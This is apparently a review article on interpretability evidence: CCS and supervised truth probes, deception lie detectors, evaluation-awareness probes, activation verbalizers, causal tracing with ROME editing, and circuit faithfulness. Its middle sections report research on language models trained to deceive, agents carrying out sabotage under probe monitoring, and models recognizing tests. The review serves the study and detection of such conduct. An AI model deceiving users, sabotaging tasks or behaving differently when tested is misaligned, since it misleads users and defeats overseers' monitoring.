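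CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions in front of the prompts. One model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the best evidence that CCS can separate what a model represents from what it outputs, but it comes from a single model, because the prefix hardly affected most of the others.

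### Any feature satisfies the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions is consistent in the same way. For example, let h be 1 for questions with more than ten words and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both CCS losses are zero and the probe is optimal by that standard, even though it sorts questions by length.

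The theorem overturns the argument that the loss singles out knowledge. CCS could still work in practice, because a linear probe on real activations may be unable to compute h, or training may never find a probe that does. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points and compared CCS with two standard methods that also use no labels but ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, which sorts points into clusters.

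One experiment used PCA, k-means and CCS to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with each prompt ending at random in "Banana" or "Shed". All three methods classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA and k-means separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead, and so did a substantial number of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy.

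A more realistic version described a character, Alice, as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the correct label for the review. In a subtler version, Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers on those texts, while PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the right answers could still be recovered from the activations.

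Farquhar and colleagues concede that their probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion. A probe could get the same score by detecting whether the "positive" or "negative" in Alice's line matched the one at the end of the prompt. Neither property is the sentiment of the review, so the result still counts against CCS. But this alternative explanation weakens their forecast that future methods will confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of characters it can simulate.

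CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, which suggests that CCS's accuracy came mostly from the paired texts and little from the consistency loss. The 2022 accuracy figures still stand, but they need a different interpretation. CCS finds the most prominent difference that remains between the paired texts after normalization, and on ordinary datasets that difference is often whether the answer is correct. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts this explanation and tries to fix the normalization step.

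### Sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested truth probes on negated sentences. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's supervised method on Meta's LLaMA 30b, training probes on labelled sentences such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" from six topics and testing them on a seventh. The last-layer probe was 82.6% accurate on scientific facts but 40.8% accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored "not" would have scored roughly 17%, so the negation had some effect on the probe's output, but too little.

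Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 52.6% and 60.1%, depending on the layer. CCS, trained on sentences paired with their negations, did no better, at 50% to 57%. In the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. This happened even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the group averages, as Burns and colleagues prescribe. However, their pairs were simpler than the question templates Burns and colleagues had used, and CCS had also been weak (about 62%) on the only model of LLaMA's type that Burns and colleagues tested. The result therefore narrows the claim for CCS to certain models and prompt formats.

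Supervised probes failed on negations largely because of their training data. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that the earlier classifier was trained only on affirmative sentences, and reports that its own classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. Levinstein and Herrmann had expected more negated examples to help, but they doubt that any training set can solve the general problem, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is uncontroversial. For these sentences, "true" and "true and commonly believed" are nearly the same property, so a probe may learn either.

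### Lie detectors and flat-earthers

Probes for deception face the same difficulty. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe in 2025 on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on models that deceived without being told to, for instance about insider trading. The probe's AUROC scores were between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the order is always wrong.

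von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked eight earlier designs, one of them in two versions, on models playing a character. They asked three models nearly 1,500 factual questions, once with the instruction to be a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this arrangement the instructions alone reveal which answer is false. For the control, they therefore placed both answers after the character's instructions, so that a probe could only go by the answer.

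A further test separated truth from obedience. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rate "(13)", which is right but disobeys the instruction, as more truthful than "[11]". These are AUROC scores for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters:

| Training data of the probe | Answers under their own instructions | Both answers under the character's instructions | Obedience test |
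|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus wrong answers given on instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

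Two earlier probes passed the control with almost no loss, and others fell below chance. On the obedience test, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 except one, whose scores were inverted on other tests too. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They note that its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because its training data contained examples where obeying meant giving a wrong answer. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since no characters appeared in its training data. But some confounders evidently remain unknown, because on a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on obedience and two similar tests but scored 0.171 on the characters.

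The verdict also depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues measure truth by what the model says as a plain assistant. Someone who thinks a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is round would consider a probe that passes their test wrong. They chose their definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood does the user the same harm whether or not the model is playing a role.

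### Truth or the expected answer?

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a truth probe's training data can make it score below chance on a model trained to deceive, even if the model hides nothing. Some researchers have read such scores as a sign that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the expected answer always match with allies, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either. But they always differ with rivals, so a probe that reads the expected answer ranks every pair in the wrong order.

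Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 until it always deceived rivals. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. At least in this game, then, the first probe's low score did not mean that the activations lacked the truth. It is unknown how much of the gain came from separating what is true from what the model says, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. Jayabahu identifies the control that would settle this, giving both probes the same number of examples, but did not run it. The prompt also states the true bit, so the second probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

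### Which deception do the probes detect?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions used to produce the training data explained 70.6% of the variation in deception probes' performance. A single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on neutral text failed after trivial changes of style, but worked on unseen styles once four styles were added to the training data. Its probes responded to the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model then deceived anyone. Such a probe could still flag a model working under deceptive instructions, but this is a narrower use than lie detection.

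When a model has learned to lie in training, its prompt contains no instruction to lie that a detector could pick up. Cooney (2026, *Did you lie?*) built 13 models with hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Across 31 models, four kinds of detector improved with model capability on lies that a prompt asked for. On the 13 trained liars, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still worked well, with 0.82 balanced accuracy, partly because the selection favoured beliefs that were readable there. The UK government's AI Security Institute adds in its summary of this work that earlier trained liars often had no verified beliefs, which makes both past successes and past failures hard to interpret.

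The strongest evidence for such probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tested falsehood probes on AI agents that carry out sabotage, with the alarm threshold set to flag 1% of innocent steps. On every agent, the best probe caught more of the steps after sabotage began than a separate language model reading along, and on one large model it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more. Choosing the best of several probes for each agent somewhat inflates the probes' results, and the two approaches were closer on AUROC. Still, a language model is a harder baseline to beat than chance. Anthropic had found that just asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82.

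All of these detectors look for falsehood or signs of deceptive intent, but a model can mislead without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false.

### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Safety tests are less useful if a model recognizes them and behaves differently. Researchers have looked for this recognition by training probes to separate test prompts from ordinary requests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. These controls catch crude shortcuts but don't account for the recognizable layout that test prompts usually have, such as a question with four lettered options.

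Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied layout and purpose separately, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. She trained an ordinary probe on benchmark questions and real user requests of similar length, then tested it on requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions and on conversational texts from a test dataset. She also trained a second probe on all four groups. The figures are the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test:

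| Training | Benchmark questions | Conversational test texts | User requests | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe's accuracy averaged about 51% across the four groups, weighted equally, compared with 99% on the two groups it was trained on. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the difference came from layout.

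The control also has weaknesses. Its conversational "tests" are only the opening lines of dialogues from a dataset, and these may not suggest a test at all, so the ordinary probe's 0.0% may be correct. A request rewritten with four options looks like an exam question, and a model could reasonably treat it as one. The second probe may have learned to recognize the four sources of text, since its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. For one small model, the results narrow the claim that probes detect awareness of testing to a claim that they detect benchmark layout. Devbunova acknowledges that the results don't show that awareness is absent.

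*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains its probe on 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, style and length, with one prompt in each pair worded as a test and the other as a request for help. The matching rules out layout as an explanation. But some of the test prompts explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe may partly detect those mentions.

### Putting activations into words

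A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Activation verbalization instead uses a second language model, the verbalizer, to describe a target model's activations in ordinary sentences. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the verbalizer while it processes a prompt that asks for a description. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all tokens at one layer and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

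Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the answers contain anything that can't be had from the target's input text. Suppose the target reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer, which sees only the activations, answers that the currency is the dollar. The target may have supplied this fact. But the verbalizer may also have worked out from the activations that the text was about the United States, and known the currency itself. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer model the input text and the question, with no activations. They averaged the accuracy over six kinds of fact, including currencies, athletes' sports and the constellations of stars:

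| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes fell far short even though the scoring favoured it by counting an answer as right if it appeared in the output from any of the verbalizer's layers. The paper concludes that neither method beats the baseline, which is true on average. The best evidence for LIT is on Llama, where it did significantly better than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 against 0.59).

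Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then asked an ordinary Llama the same questions, showing it only the reconstruction. Its average over the six kinds of fact was again 0.64. The activations therefore hold enough of the text to explain LIT's score without any knowledge from the target model.

To find out whether verbalizers can convey such knowledge, they invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When names and attributes followed real-world associations, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, although the verbalizer had not been trained on these people. The associations accounted for much of this accuracy, since the text-only baseline reached 36%. When the attributes were shuffled among the people, LIT fell to 3% on countries and stayed below 10%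 on everything else. With wholly invented attributes, both methods scored zero on all six, although the target had learned them. The shuffled version is the fairer test, because the invented attributes required the verbalizer to produce made-up words it had never seen.

In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target had not. LIT still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes answered 24% to 50%. Li and colleagues say that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would explain part of these scores. But Patchscopes scored 18% to 47% when the target had learned about the people, so its answers hardly depended on what the target had learned.

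These results show that such fact questions are not good evidence that verbalizers reveal what a target model knows. They do support a smaller claim, that the activations carry enough of the input text for a verbalizer to answer questions about it. Li and colleagues tested only models of about 8 billion parameters and still think the approach is promising. They suggest, but have not run, a test using questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer switched to the target's answer when it received the target's activations, that would be some evidence that the description came from the target.

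## Does locating a fact in a model show where to edit it?

Probes and verbalizers extract information from activations, but some researchers also claim to know which weights store a fact. One way to test such a claim is to change those weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and then rewrote facts there. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the location. Later control experiments showed that the traced location doesn't predict where an edit will work, and that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored.

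### Tracing the Space Needle to a layer

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that uses three runs of the model. For example, the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" should continue with "Seattle". The probabilities here come from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher stores its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
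2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean activation at one token and one layer (or a few adjacent layers) and lets the model compute the rest. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the answer.

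The researcher repeats the third run for every combination of token and layer. The effect of each combination is the probability after restoration minus the probability in the corrupted run.

Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 factual statements. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name ("le", if the model splits "Needle" in two) recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points and the attention sublayers' at 1.6. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt was also effective, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

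Meng and colleagues also restored clean states while freezing the MLPs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so their information evidently passes through the MLPs above them. They inferred that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention heads in higher layers copy to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting the fact

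Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output matrix W of one MLP as a memory. An input vector k, the key, stands for the subject, and Wk, the value, stands for what the memory returns. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key k\* for the Space Needle and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

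The matrix C records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, so that the edit disturbs those keys as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*.

Suppose C is the identity matrix and vectors have two numbers. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and W turns it into (5, 0), where a larger first number makes "Seattle" more likely and a larger second number makes "Paris" more likely. To get (0, 5) instead, the edit changes W's output for every key by (−5, 5) times the key's first number. The output for a subject with the key (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for one with the key (0.6, 0.8), perhaps another Seattle landmark, shifts by (−3, 3) towards "Paris".

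To get k\*, ROME averages the subject's activations over several texts that end with the subject's name. To get v\*, it optimizes for the MLP output that makes the new answer most likely while preserving what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". So ROME searches for a vector that produces "Paris" and doesn't have to find or remove anything that encodes "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own dataset of false statements to insert. They counted how often the edited model preferred the new answer to the true one, whether this carried over to paraphrases, and how often the model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects. The scores on GPT-2 XL were:

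| Editing method | New answer preferred | Also in paraphrases | Similar subjects right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

They then applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and paraphrase scores peaked at layer 18, close to where tracing had found its largest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But the tracing effects and the paraphrase scores were both averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing finds a large effect for that fact.

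### Testing one fact at a time

Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They kept 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was a fact to locate. ROME and a related method usually edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of these facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact and layer, they computed the share of the lost probability that restoration recovers:

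tracing effect = (p(true answer | noise, restored activation) − p(true answer | noise)) / (p(true answer | clean) − p(true answer | noise)).

If restoring a layer brings "Seattle" back to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. The success of an edit at the same layer is

rewrite score = (p(new answer after edit) − p(new answer before)) / (1 − p(new answer before)).

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

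At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also used regressions to predict the rewrite score, and compared their R², the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for. A regression using only the layer ROME edited, which predicts that layer's average score for every fact, had an R² of 0.947. One using only the tracing effect had an R² of 0.016. Using both gave an R² of 0.948, so adding the tracing effect to the layer accounted for another 0.1% of the variation.

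ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation behind the 0.947 probably comes from the difference between the last layer and all the others. The 0.947 therefore doesn't show that the choice between layers 5 and 17 matters much for the rewrite score. A tracing score also has little left to predict when nearly every edit succeeds.

The ceiling doesn't explain the whole result, though. Paraphrase scores varied more within each layer, and there adding tracing raised the R² only from 0.279 to 0.303. With constrained fine-tuning of a single layer instead of ROME, it rose from 0.756 to 0.758. Hase and colleagues also looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where location should matter most, and the R² for ROME rose from 0.927 to 0.929. Results were similar on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset,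 and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise.

### Four other kinds of edit

Inserting a false answer may be an unfair test, since the place where a model stores "Seattle" isn't necessarily the best place to put "Paris". Hase and colleagues therefore tried four more tasks, each with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (a version that spreads the change over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in R² among the four methods from adding the tracing effect.

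| Task | Goal of the edit | Largest increase in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

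The erasure result is the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help most when the aim is to delete it. Tracing results were linked to editing success only with fact forcing, where, for fine-tuning five layers, R² rose from 0.634 with the layer alone to 0.666 with tracing added. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

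Fact forcing has no practical use. It takes the noisy prompt from causal tracing and tries to recover the true answer, as in the restored run. Tracing effects therefore helped predict editing success only slightly, and only when the edit closely resembled the tracing experiment.

### A wrong location or a different question?

Hase and colleagues prefer to explain these results by a difference between causal tracing and editing, rather than by tracing finding the wrong place. Tracing finds activations that carry information about the answer during a run, while editing finds weights where a change can alter the answer.

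An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layers that store the fact, because every layer adds to the same running total, the residual stream. Suppose layers 10 to 14 together add 6 points in favour of "Seattle" over "Paris", and an edit makes layer 20 add 9 points for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but the weights in layers 10 to 14 are unchanged. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

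Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit in one of those layers should succeed whether or not the old fact was stored there, so its success can't confirm the traced location. It is unclear whether the layers are that interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT for the claim that reordering layers changes little, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

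Some evidence also supports the view that tracing itself is inaccurate. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", in 145 pairs of prompts. The MLP effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped subjects. Across window sizes (the number of adjacent layers restored at once), the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

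Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never meets in ordinary text. When GPT-2 small had to complete "John gave a book to" with the other name in the prompt, noise made one attention head look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps. But they do not call the results with noise illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the swapped prompts gave the sharper peak. A swap also keeps whatever the two subjects share, such as being a famous European landmark, so the two corruptions may partly measure different information.

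Other settings also change the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a 2024 guide, warns that the results of noise corruption depend heavily on the noise level, though Meng and colleagues report that their results held under several noise settings. The window of restored layers matters because it is cut short near the model's first and last layers. With a window of ten, the figure for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the figure for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which favours layer 5. When Hase and colleagues used a smaller window, the effect peaked near the first and last layers for more facts.

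The choice of metric also matters. If noise has cut the probability of "Paris" to 0.001, restoring a component that works against "Paris" can lower that probability by at most 0.001, so the component appears to have no effect. The difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" can still fall, which would reveal the effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped prompts and logit differences for these reasons.

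These findings make the sharp peak in the middle layers less certain, but they don't account for the results of Hase and colleagues, who found no useful link between tracing and editing success when they used window sizes of five and ten or zeroed activations. Repeating their regressions with swapped subjects would be worthwhile. For now, the claim that tracing shows which layer to edit is overturned for the models and simple facts they tested, and the tracing measurements need reinterpreting. Tracing was more useful for choosing which token to edit. Edits worked better on average at the last token of the subject, although Hase and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether this held for individual facts.

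### Successful edits at random places

Interpretability researchers often make the opposite inference, treating a successful edit as evidence of location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this inference on a published method for making a model more truthful. The model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to separate true from false answers and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method shifts those heads' outputs in the direction from false answers to true ones.

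As a first control, Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random heads, repeated this 16 times, and scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random ones often had no noticeable effect. From this result alone, a researcher would have concluded that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

But the same activations determine both which heads the method selects and how far it shifts them. At a head where the probe finds little, the estimated direction may be mostly noise, so the edit could fail even if a good one exists. Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained a small change to the model, writing only through the chosen heads, to favour true answers over false ones. This worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as across all heads, and often just as well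 at the 16 random heads.

A further test used 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of them each matched training on all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work as well, and truthfulness can't usefully be said to be located in each of them. The selected heads kept a small advantage when the model had to choose between given answers, so they may still be involved in how it rates true statements.

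A defender of localization can object that the optimized edits are not entirely local. The strength of each edit depends on a learned combination of the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Only the edit's output is restricted to the chosen heads, so an edit at one head can use information from the others. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one model. Still, published edits rarely prove that a place is special, since a suitable edit elsewhere might work as well. To test this, researchers need to compare them with edits at random places, optimized just as carefully. ROME also optimizes its edit for each layer, which may be why it succeeds almost everywhere.

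### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed more narrowly that a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" depends on two to five MLP neurons. Their method scores each neuron with integrated gradients and selects those that score high across many prompts about the same fact. Setting these knowledge neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on other answers.

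Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, such as "Carl cures those horses". In BERT, one neuron had high scores for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", so the method locates grammatical number as readily as it locates facts such as capital cities.

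The small number of neurons is weak evidence that a fact is localized. Niu and colleagues describe a search that keeps neurons scoring at least 20% of the maximum in at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusts the 70% threshold until two to five neurons are left. A fact spread over hundreds of neurons would therefore also end up with a handful. Editing the neurons mostly shifted probabilities without changing which word the model preferred. This fits the table above, where editing knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL raised the share of successful insertions only from 22.2% to 28.7%.

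Niu and colleagues also tested whether an edit changes a fact or only one wording of it. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. If its answers reflect that dentists treat toothaches, they should also reflect that dentists treat tooth pain. The editing method ROME failed both kinds of test. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which edits carried over to paraphrases about 90% of the time, but to consequences only about 50% of the time. For example, after an edit changes where someone studied from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should give the city where they studied as Boston, not Dublin.

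They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use and not knowledge, but the experiments support only the more modest conclusion that a model doesn't necessarily store a fact in the few neurons that affect its answer. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME edits one direction of a fact at a time, so a model may well store "Canada's capital" and "capital of Canada" separately. A memory can also hold rules of grammar as well as facts. Researchers disagreed about the location too. Dai and colleagues placed facts in the top layers of BERT, while Meng and colleagues placed them in the middle layers of GPT.

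### Where localization might still help

Barez and colleagues still list localization as a route to knowledge editing in their 2026 survey, and some recent results favour it. In *ManiEdit* (2026), adding a step called Pivot Localization to an existing editing method improved its answers to the original question in all six combinations of model and benchmark, in one case from 16.08 to 28.93 on a measure of overlap with the reference text. Removing the step from the paper's own method lowered the score by 3.83 points on average. These comparisons show that the step helps, but a comparison with an equally elaborate step that picks locations at random would better show how much the choice of location matters.

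*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that papers on editing and unlearning (removing information from a trained model) commonly report that localization beats random choice by a wide margin, contrary to its own findings on further training. It suggests that the task matters because factual knowledge depends mainly on MLPs, whose role changes little as training continues, while skills such as continuing a repeated pattern depend on attention heads, and the components responsible can shift. Its comparison of unlearning biology knowledge with unlearning one such skill supported this explanation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that ablating particular attention heads can remove specific capabilities. Locating a capability in attention heads may thus be informative about the current model but a poor guide to where later training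 will act.

All these studies lack an independent record of where the information is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, created one by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups, and each group's data could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The task was then to make the model forget three groups and remember the other three.

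Boglioni and colleagues scored each unlearning method by whether it changed the weights that held the data more than other weights, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three leading methods, SimNPO, reached only 0.515. SimNPO has no step for locating data, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the data's location and, as expected, scored 0.915. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, was the weakest at forgetting.

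The difference showed when they trained the models further on other invented people and then asked each one repeatedly for the deleted addresses. Models edited with AlphaEdit or with MemFlex, which also tries to locate information first, revealed a large part of the addresses. Those edited with SimNPO revealed fewer, and those edited with the informed method the fewest. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the informed method. Knowing the right location can therefore make deletion last longer, a benefit that tests of the model's immediate answers miss.

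The test puts methods that work with whole layers at a disadvantage, because the chosen weights are scattered at random. But Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, and it was no better. AlphaEdit also relied on earlier advice to edit the early and middle layers, without new causal tracing of these models. And ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to 5% of the weights. As Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge, a fact in an ordinary model may have no compact location, in which case even perfect tracing couldn't show where to edit.

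## What happens to a circuit when the ablation is changed?

A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers claim carries out a whole task. It consists of some of the model's components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. But there are several ways to ablate a component, and the choice can affect both the circuit's score and which circuit researchers find.

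### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary", which can be found by simply listing the names so far, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one left. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

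The circuit has 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this signal to keep the last heads in the chain from attending to "John", so the last heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Other heads lower the logit of the right name, and backup heads supply that name when researchers remove the heads that normally do.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all attention heads outside it and left the MLPs running. The average logit difference was 0.46 below that of the full model, or about 3.10. Researchers usually express this as a percentage:

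faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full model).

The result is 3.10/3.56, or 87%.

Wang and colleagues found that this number isn't enough to tell whether a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right name, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the published circuit did. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the gap between the two reached 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference they were trying to explain.

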